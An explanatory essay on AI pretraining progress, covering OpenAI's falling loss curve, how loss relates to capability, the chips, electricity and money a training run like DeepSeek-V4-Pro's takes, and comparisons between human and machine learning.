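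On this account, the slope of 0.156 partly reflects a backlog from the stall, and it will flatten once the backlog is gone. Over the stall and recovery together, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 by about the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.15, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice METR's early slope and less than a third of the later one.

How much extra compute would such a fall take? The answer depends on the irreducible loss E of OpenAI's code, which nobody has published. With Epoch AI's refitted constants, the Chinchilla formula makes the reducible loss proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so

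increase in compute = [(0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E)]^(1/0.178)

| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times |

Those constants come from training runs on web text with the methods of 2022, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They still show why an outsider can't work out how much compute was used from a plot of loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. More compute would explain the break if the points from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 lay on one smooth curve, but if the newer points lay below the curve through the older ones, OpenAI would have found better methods.

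Better methods must have played some part. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast they improve. Each is roughly a threefold or fourfold gain a year, which halves the compute needed for a given result every six to eight months. At threefold a year, the compute used to train GPT-4 would have been about 20 times as effective by December 2025. Given the Chinchilla exponent, that gain should have removed about 40% of the reducible loss, even if OpenAI had never increased its spending on a training run.

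Prediction didn't improve, at least on this test. The most likely reason is that OpenAI used the savings to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $5 for GPT-4o fourteen months later. If a company keeps its loss constant while shrinking its models, and then scales up again, it gets the benefit of several years of better methods all at once. The resulting improvement would then come from both delayed scaling and better methods.

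The most consequential explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's earlier estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since that month, as measured by Anthropic's own version of a capability index. METR thought AI was probably behind much of this but had no decisive evidence. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread of comments begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic may instead have scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, since they weren't good enough at the time.

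That argument works for capability scores but not for loss, which reinforcement learning hardly changes. Something in pretraining must explain OpenAI's break, and AI help with pretraining is at least plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observed that many past improvements in training corpora are the kind an automated researcher could find by training on different selections of text and comparing the results.

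However, the timing makes AI help a weak explanation for why the break began. A model released in February or March 2026 came from research done mostly in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects the burst of AI-assisted advances in pretraining to come later, as early as 2027. AI help could explain more of why the loss kept falling in the months after the break.

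On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's losses. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test sets, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

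Causes shared by every laboratory, such as better AI assistants, should speed up both curves, while causes specific to OpenAI should affect only its own. The published data suggest that causes specific to OpenAI had a large effect and that shared causes may have had some. Pretraining apparently didn't stall at Anthropic in 2024, which is evidence against a general stall that year.

### What a lower loss says about ability

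Loss was a very good guide to the capabilities of base models before reasoning training. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. The average score rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits the models needed to compress held-out text fell, with a correlation of around −0.95 between score and bits. Loss also has an advantage over benchmarks, which become useless when models answer nearly everything correctly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

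Reasoning models became more capable without a matching drop in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If these are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the gap equals about 16 months of the usual progress at the frontier. Anthropic also found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised its models' scores but barely changed their loss.

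The loss only measures how well a model predicts existing text. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write thousands of tokens of its own before answering, notice mistakes and try another approach, and the loss on somebody else's code can't measure those skills. According to OpenAI, letting a model reason first doesn't lower its perplexity either.

Loss can also be high for trivial reasons. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so a single occurrence of the word "zebra" in the text makes its loss infinite, even though the model might be very good at everything else.

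Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress happens without any change in loss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, from 8 billion parameters to a trillion. It fitted a simple formula:

ECI score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The loss was adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The constant c measures how much models improved each year when their base models were equally good at prediction. It was 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so gains at a fixed loss made up 52% of the total pace (range 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

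The other half can't simply be credited to pretraining, because the formula adds the effects of loss and time. It can't account for reinforcement learning working better on a better base model, which most people in the field believe happens. Open-weight developers can also train on answers from stronger closed models, which raises scores at a given loss but isn't an option for a company at the frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. It is still the best available number on a question that people mostly argue about with anecdotes.

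Loss and capability in frontier models have not always improved together. In 2024 the capability scores of OpenAI's models rose faster while their loss did not improve. In 2026 loss began to fall faster, but neither ECI nor METR's index shows a break at that point. Epoch AI lists two OpenAI models from either side of that change, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) at 154.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at 157.9. That is a gain of 3.2 points in twelve weeks, or about 14 a year, slightly below the long-run frontier trend of 16.6. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so this comparison could easily miss a modest acceleration.

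On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers offered an explanation in a note, which they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. Techkoll reports that the balance between this skill and prediction has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let a model use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect either kind of progress. Progress could therefore have come mostly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from better prediction since then, while the scores remained steady.

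An older result from Epoch AI fits this idea. Progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, while progress on the fourth, based on an unusual set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the ability to use many tokens well helps less there. But Epoch AI also points out that several things changed in the same few months, including the amount of computation spent on each answer and the amount of reinforcement learning, so nobody can say which of them caused the speedup.

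### Mathematics built on the newest base models

OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the work on 372 open problems that the company released in October 2026. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%, and 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

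An OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. According to Techkoll, OpenAI announced in early December that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that any four-dimensional shape that can be stretched into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, without creases.

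It is hard to say how much of this is due to pretraining. Each of the October results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation, which Leech and colleagues roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. No base model would continue a text productively for that long. Reinforcement learning taught the model to do so, and OpenAI decided how much to spend on each problem. But o3 had reinforcement learning without a low loss, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss without much training in reasoning, and neither solved hundreds of open problems. That suggests reinforcement learning and a low loss both matter, although reinforcement learning also improved a great deal in the meantime.

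A cleaner test would give an old and a new base model the same post-training, the same number of tokens and the same problems. OpenAI could run it, at considerable expense. Even then, the result might not give a single percentage for pretraining's share of the improvement, because the share can depend on the order of the changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old base model solves none of 100 problems by itself and 2 after reinforcement learning, while the new one solves 1 by itself and 20 after reinforcement learning. Upgrading the base model first adds 1 problem and reinforcement learning then adds 19, so pretraining's share is 5%. Starting with reinforcement learning adds 2 problems and upgrading the base model then adds 18, so pretraining's share is 90%.

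## The chips, electricity and money a training run takes

Renting the chips for the final pretraining run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, would cost about $15 million, a small part of the cost of developing such a model. This estimate is possible because DeepSeek published the model's active parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the size of their training runs secret, so an open model is the best guide to what pretraining costs.

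Kimi K3 is newer than DeepSeek's model and has about twice as many active parameters, so if Moonshot AI used as many tokens as DeepSeek, its training run took about twice as much compute.

### From tokens to dollars

| Step | Calculation | Result | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Published by DeepSeek |
| Chip time | ÷ 368 trillion FLOP per second | 7.3 million chip-hours | Measured on a similar model |
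| Duration | ÷ 10,000 chips | 30 days | Assumed |
| Electricity | × 1.2 kilowatts per chip | 8,800 megawatt-hours | Assumed |
| Rent | × $2 per chip-hour | $15 million | Assumed |

The speed in the second row is for NVIDIA's H100 chip, a common choice since 2023. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) measured it while training DeepSeek-V3, the large design that preceded V4. DeepSeek may have used other chips for V4. The same software reached 1,048 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's newer GB200, which would cut the chip time to 2.6 million hours.

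The method can also be checked against DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek disclosed that model's chip time in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation gives 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.7 million, on a version of the H100 with slower networking. The estimate for V4-Pro is probably a little low too, since it leaves out restarts and the extra computation for long sequences.

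The electricity figure is less certain. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the power for the server's processors, memory, fans and network brings this to roughly 1,000. Cooling and power conversion add perhaps 20%, for a total of about 1,200 watts. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic models, uses a higher ratio, 1.35, for a supercomputer in Luxembourg. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, counts 560 watts per chip module and nothing for cooling. At that rate, DeepSeek's run would use 4,100 megawatt-hours. At 1,200 watts, it would use about twice as much, roughly what 800 American homes use in a year.

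At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost $700,000, or 5% of the rent. Most of the rent covers the cost of the chips, which the owner has to recover within a few years, before newer chips make them uncompetitive. So cheaper hardware lowers the bill far more than cheaper power. *Puro-2B* (2026) prices the training of a 2-billion-parameter model on gaming graphics cards at $6,891 for 22,514 chip-hours, or 31 cents per chip-hour.

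### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built to do many multiplications and additions at once. It has thousands of simple arithmetic units, while an ordinary processor has a few dozen complex cores that can run any program quickly. The accelerator's design suits neural networks because nearly all of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers.

A chip's arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them, so the speed of its memory matters as much as the speed of its arithmetic. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads, or some of its arithmetic units will be idle. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, so the chip has to apply each parameter it loads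 to about 300 tokens. This is one reason developers process text in large batches.

Mixtures of experts make this harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of the 384 experts in a layer, so each expert gets one token in 64 on average. For every expert to get 300 tokens, the layer has to process about 19,000 at once.

Chips also spend time exchanging data, so training runs reach well under their peak speed.

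| Model | Chip and number format | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuLan-Mini (2.4 billion parameters) | A800, 16-bit | 161 | 52% |
| Cosmos3-Super | GB200, 16-bit | 673 | 30% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | H200, 16-bit | 254 to 261 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100, 8-bit | 368 | 19% |

The first row comes from *Puro-2B* and the third from *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026). *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a model of images and video, whose smaller version reached only 23% because smaller models give each chip less arithmetic for every exchange of data. Nemotron-3-Nano and DeepSeek-V3 are mixtures of experts, which can still be good value at a low share of peak because they do far less arithmetic per token than a dense model with as many parameters.

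Developers can also save time by using numbers with fewer bits, which take less memory and network traffic and let the chip do more operations per second. NVIDIA trained most of Nemotron 3 Ultra with 4-bit numbers. To measure the effect on quality, the company copied the model at three points in training, switched the copies to 16-bit numbers and continued training them for 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies.

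According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model with the loss predicted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about a third more compute to lower its loss by even 0.3%. Training with 4-bit numbers could still be worthwhile, because arithmetic with them can be at least twice as fast as with 8-bit numbers on chips that support it.

### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to train on one chip. For each parameter, the chips must store its current value, the adjustment the backward pass calculated, and one or two running averages that smooth the adjustments. Together these take roughly 12 to 16 bytes. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 19 to 26 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 240 to 320 H100s before any text has gone through the network.

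Developers have several ways to divide the work, and large runs combine them.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and different text | Adjustments to the parameters, once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each grid of parameters | Partial results, within every layer |
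| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to an expert and back |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections because the chips exchange results many times in each step, so developers usually confine it to chips in the same server or rack. Pipeline parallelism sends less data between chips, but the chips holding the later layers sit idle until the earlier layers finish. To reduce this idle time, the training program sends several small batches through in succession.

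A small model needs few of these methods. The team that adapted Nemotron-3-Nano to Indian languages used 256 chips in groups of eight. Each group divided the experts among its chips and worked on different text. To train V4, DeepSeek combined pipeline and expert parallelism with a method that divides long sequences among chips.

The chips also have to exchange a lot of data at every step. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on up to 94.4 million tokens per step, so the run took at least 350,000 steps. On 10,000 H100s, each step would take about 7.5 seconds. In that time, every copy of the model has to share adjustments for all 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. *DeepSeek-V4* describes sending the experts' adjustments as 16-bit numbers, which halves the traffic, then adding them at 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up. The program also does much of the communication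 while the arithmetic units do other work.

The fastest systems are much faster than this imaginary cluster. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports training trillion-parameter models at more than 10^19 operations a second. A system that kept up that speed could do the training computation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 11 days.

### When something breaks

Failures often interrupt training on a large cluster. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours, and one of 100,000 about every half hour. The training program therefore saves a copy of its state at regular intervals. After a failure, engineers or automatic tools replace the faulty machine, and training resumes from the last copy. Saving more often reduces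 the work lost at each failure but takes more time.

Training can also fail when every chip works. The loss sometimes jumps suddenly, and going back to an earlier copy of the model doesn't always help, because the loss may jump again. DeepSeek traced its jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. In response, it chose experts using a slightly older version of the parameters. This took about 20% more time, so the program did it only after a jump and later switched back. DeepSeek also limited some of the values inside each expert to between −10 and 10. The company says it doesn't fully understand why either method works.

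DeepSeek also made its software add numbers in the same order every time. Computers round their results, so changing the order changes the last digits, and those differences can grow during training. Engineers can find the cause of a jump more easily if a repeated run gives exactly the same numbers.

Training runs can avoid these problems. *Kimi K2* reports no jumps in loss during pretraining, thanks to a method that limits the values in the attention step. But training still needs expert supervision. When Nemotron 3 Ultra's training went wrong, NVIDIA tried switching from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers, but this didn't fix the problem.

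### The largest runs and sites

The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, or 52 times as much as pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At the rates in the table above, it would have taken 380 million H100-hours and 450,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $750 million.

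xAI didn't publish these numbers. Outsiders infer them from the number of chips a company has, how long a run seems to have lasted and what the company says about earlier models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose about pretraining, using the criteria of a transparency index. The index asks only for compute and chip-hours to one significant figure, which would be enough to replace most of this guesswork.

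Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, so the cost of training has grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year. If the cost of the largest run kept growing at that rate from $750 million in mid-2025, it would reach about $9 billion by mid-2027. It is unclear whether the rate has continued, because a model from July 2025 still held the record a year later. Either growth had slowed or companies had become more secretive.

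Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. According to Epoch AI, the time that leading models spend in training has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. This can't go on for much longer, because a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would get a better model by starting later with newer chips and methods. On the current trend, training runs will reach nine months around 2027, and after that companies will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

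The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI estimates it has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site could work on one model at the speed assumed above, it would repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining in five hours. Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at its Hyperion site by January 2028. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A site of that size takes about two years to build.

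### What the final run leaves out

The $15 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only one successful pretraining run. When DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million, many people took this to be the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Before a large run, developers train many small models to choose the design, settings and text. They also generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared OpenAI with the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, whose spending became public when they listed on the stock market. At all three, final training runs made up less than half of spending on compute for research and development. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked.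 MiniMax did spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai didn't, and three companies are too few to show whether followers generally do.

The Swiss project provides a more direct measurement. The logged production runs for *Apertus 1.5*, which continued training an earlier model, took about 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours the project received. The rest also had to cover experiments, evaluation and post-training. If DeepSeek's final run made up the same share of its project, its $15 million cost would imply $66 million for the whole project. But the share varies a lot. The Noor team used 10.7 megawatt-hours for research and 41.6 for its main training runs, though its largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

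Running finished models is another large expense. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, which takes this figure to cover all of Anthropic's compute for research and development. Running models for customers cost roughly another $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion of Anthropic's total expenses, which were about $9.7 billion, went to staff and everything else.

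Licences for text can also cost more than a training run. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, many times the cost of renting chips for DeepSeek's run. Developers pay only to collect and clean most web text, though courts are still deciding how freely they may use it.

The cost of a model can correctly be given as either the rent for the chips or the price of buying them. A company that rents pays for the data centre through the hourly price. A company that bought 10,000 H100s at roughly $30,000 each would spend $300 million on chips alone, 20 times the rent for the month that DeepSeek's run would take, but it could then use them for other work for several years.

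### What the companies spend in total

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its prospectus gives figures that outsiders could previously only estimate. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone. If the two figures count the same things, spending rose by about two thirds from the first quarter to the second.

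The $567 billion covers future commitments, some lasting up to 20 years, so comparing it with one year's spending is misleading. The total also covers running models for customers as well as training them. SpaceX is to supply up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic also plans to lease data centres set up for its own use and rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it.

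OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Researchers have to estimate how many chips most companies use, which can differ greatly from how many they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers rent most of their computing power, and that chip owners also rent chips to competitors.

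### Training's share of electricity

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 million megawatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 figures. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about one part in 55,000 of that. Even Grok 4 took only about a thousandth, at the rates assumed above. Experiments, answering users and ordinary internet services account for nearly all the rest.

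The agency projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI facilities will account for roughly three quarters of the increase. Final training runs will directly cause only a small part of that increase. But they also help determine how large the biggest sites must be, because training one model works best with many chips close together, while the chips used to answer users can be spread across the world.

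A large site can strain the local grid even if its share of world demand is small. The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 12 megawatts, which many existing industrial sites can supply. A gigawatt site needs more than 80 times as much and would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours in a year at full power. The climate effect also depends on the source of the power. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus runs on hydropower and uses lake water for cooling.

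### Matching DeepSeek with a fiftieth of the compute

The cost of reaching a given result falls quickly. In September 2026 the American start-up Magic announced that it had matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for about $0.5 million. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) attributes the saving to tens of changes in the network's design, the training algorithm, the training objective and the choice of text. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, and this model predicted the test text better than any public base model.

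The test measures loss in bits per byte on text that Magic kept out of training. Magic trained models at several levels of compute and drew a curve through their losses. It calculated the saving by comparing the compute at which the curve reached DeepSeek's loss with the compute DeepSeek had used.

| Test text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Magic's cheaper model | Magic's larger model | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
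| Private program code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Worked mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times |

Magic sensibly removed test documents that overlapped with its training text and had another company, Fireworks, confirm the losses of the competing models. But the savings depend heavily on the subject. For research papers, they ranged from 21 times in mathematics to 120 times in computer science. Magic wants to automate programming and AI research, so it chose training text to suit that goal and gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport, whereas DeepSeek needed a model that was good at everything. A model with more recent training text may also have an advantage on recent papers.

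Part of Magic's saving may also come from DeepSeek's decision to overtrain. DeepSeek used 670 tokens per active parameter, and the refitted Chinchilla formula suggests that a compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss with about a third of the training compute. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes dense models. If Magic trained close to the optimum, about a factor of three in its saving could come from DeepSeek's preference for a model that takes less compute to run, rather than from a better method.

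The saving in money may also be smaller than the saving in compute. Half a million dollars is about a thirtieth of the $15 million estimated above, but at Magic's price per operation, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $25 million, or fifty times as much as Magic's. The difference may arise partly because the estimates assume different chips and prices, but a method that needs fewer operations can also perform them more slowly.

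Magic also has a more efficient competitor than DeepSeek. Moonshot reports on its product site that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 (Kimi, 2026). Magic reports a saving of 31 times over Kimi K2 on private code, which would leave about 12 times over Kimi K3. The "more than 10 times" in Magic's title is therefore easier to believe as a general advantage than the 50 times. That would still be a very large advantage, at least for predicting text.

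### Why totals rise anyway

The estimates in the previous section suggest that better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss to a third each year. Chips also provide 49% more performance per dollar each year. Together, these gains would cut the cost of repeating last year's training result by a factor of about 4.5.

Hardly any leading company wants that, because customers can move to a competitor with a better model. With the Chinchilla exponent, a company that kept its budget constant would remove about 23% of the reducible loss each year. If it also increased its spending at the usual rate, it would remove 38%, because its compute would grow fivefold and better methods would make that equivalent to a 15-fold increase. Greater efficiency means each dollar buys a larger improvement, which is a reason to spend more. Magic responded to its own saving by training with ten times the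 compute, and said it would scale further.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was a little over twice what it spent on compute. That doesn't make the company profitable, since it has other costs, but it helps persuade investors to pay for more chips. Suppliers are also helping with financing, and Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion for Anthropic's infrastructure. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near future.

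The supply of chips is a harder limit to overcome. Since 2024, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, half the growth factor of the largest training runs. Leading companies can grow faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI points out that they still use a minority of the world's AI compute. But a company that started with a tenth of the supply and doubled its share every year would need all of it in a little over three years. Its training compute could then grow only as fast as the chip supply, and the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

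## Human and machine learning compared by data, energy and computation

By the age of 20, an ordinary person has taken in a few hundred million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 25 trillion words, roughly 100,000 times as many. People usually cite this gap as evidence that humans learn far more efficiently than language models. The energy gap is smaller for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and nobody knows whether there is a gap in computation.

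### A lifetime of words

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by extrapolating from samples. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and 30 to 40 million as roughly the most a child hears by age three. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30,000 words a day, which is probably high for a typical home. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, recorders near 84 young children picked up an average of 17,267 adult words a day, with a range of 4,228 to 34,418.

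To estimate how many words adults encounter, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) started with a study in which students wore microphones and spoke about 16,000 words a day, and assumed that people hear as many words as they say. *How Many Words Do We Know?* also includes estimates for two extreme cases, a person who watches television constantly and one who reads 16 hours a day at 300 words a minute.

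| Way of counting | Words a year | Words by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average from the children's recordings | 6.3 million | 126 million |
| 30,000 words a day | 11 million | 219 million |
| Conversation, spoken and heard | 11.7 million | 234 million |
| Constant television | 27 million | 545 million |
| Constant reading | 105 million | 2.1 billion |

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, cite 350 million words by college age, so 200 million to 350 million is a fair range for most people.

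DeepSeek's corpus of 25 trillion words is about 106,000 times the person's 234 million. The fair range puts this ratio between 71,000 and 124,000. For the same person, the ratio for Xiaomi's larger corpus would be 154,000. The constant reader would need 236,000 years to finish DeepSeek's corpus. A three-year-old who has heard 35 million words already speaks in sentences, and DeepSeek's corpus is about 700,000 times that amount.

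Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, makes the best-known recent case that the data gap between models and people is real and important, and puts it at close to a millionfold. If a person takes in 234 million words, a gap that large would require a training corpus of about 310 trillion tokens, which is roughly all the usable public text that Epoch AI estimates exists. No developer has reported training on anywhere near that much, so a factor of 100,000 is the better estimate for now.

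The ratio compares amounts of text, not skills. The person learns a language or two and perhaps one trade, while the model can write in dozens of languages, program and explain tax law. Nobody knows how many tokens a model would need to match only the skills of one particular adult. Houghton and colleagues add that the comparison may mislead because people hear words in a rich setting, while a model gets only the text.

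### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so over 20 years, or 175,000 hours, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining was 8,800 megawatt-hours, about 2,500 times as much, and the estimate for Grok 4 was 450,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 130,000 times as much.

*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) gives a ratio of a million between the energy used by machines and by brains, even after allowing for the years a brain spends learning. This is too high, because a million times the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses while learning is 3,500 gigawatt-hours, almost eight times the estimate for training Grok 4. The ratio is closer to right for power, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws 12 megawatts, 600,000 times as much as a brain.

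The figure for human learning covers only the brain, but a brain can't learn without a body. The whole body uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. The figure for DeepSeek leaves out the experiments before the final run.

### Computation

Neurons don't multiply and add numbers, so a brain has no FLOP count, but researchers can estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making this estimate. Estimates based on what neurons and synapses do ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and unlikely that a computer would need more than 10^21.

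Twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so each estimate gives a total for growing up.

| Assumed speed of a brain (FLOP per second) | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1,500 times as much |
| 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 15 times as much |
| 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | About a seventh |
| 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^29 | About 1/65,000 |

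Estimates of the brain's computation differ so much that the brain could be either the more or the less compute-efficient learner. Under the middle estimate, DeepSeek's run used 15 times as much computation as the brain, and an H100 uses about 160 times as much energy per operation. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the roughly 2,500-fold gap in energy.

The middle estimate also implies that a person does about 7,000 times as much computation per word as DeepSeek's training program did. Much of that computation goes into seeing, moving and other functions, so the figure for language alone is lower. Still, a brain gets few words and can do a lot of computation on each, whereas developers have been short of chips rather than text. When Kim and colleagues trained language models with limited text and plenty of computation, the models needed about a quarter to a fifth as much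 text as standard training, a reduction far smaller than the factor of 100,000.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the newborn's brain, while a language model starts from random numbers. Many people therefore think it unfair to count only the words a person hears after birth when comparing how much data each learns from.

Animals are born with many abilities. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Zador points out that a colt walks within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution selects the rules for wiring up a brain, using the lives of quadrillions of animals as data. In the inner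 loop, each animal learns within its own lifetime. An artificial neural network has to get from training what animals get from both loops.

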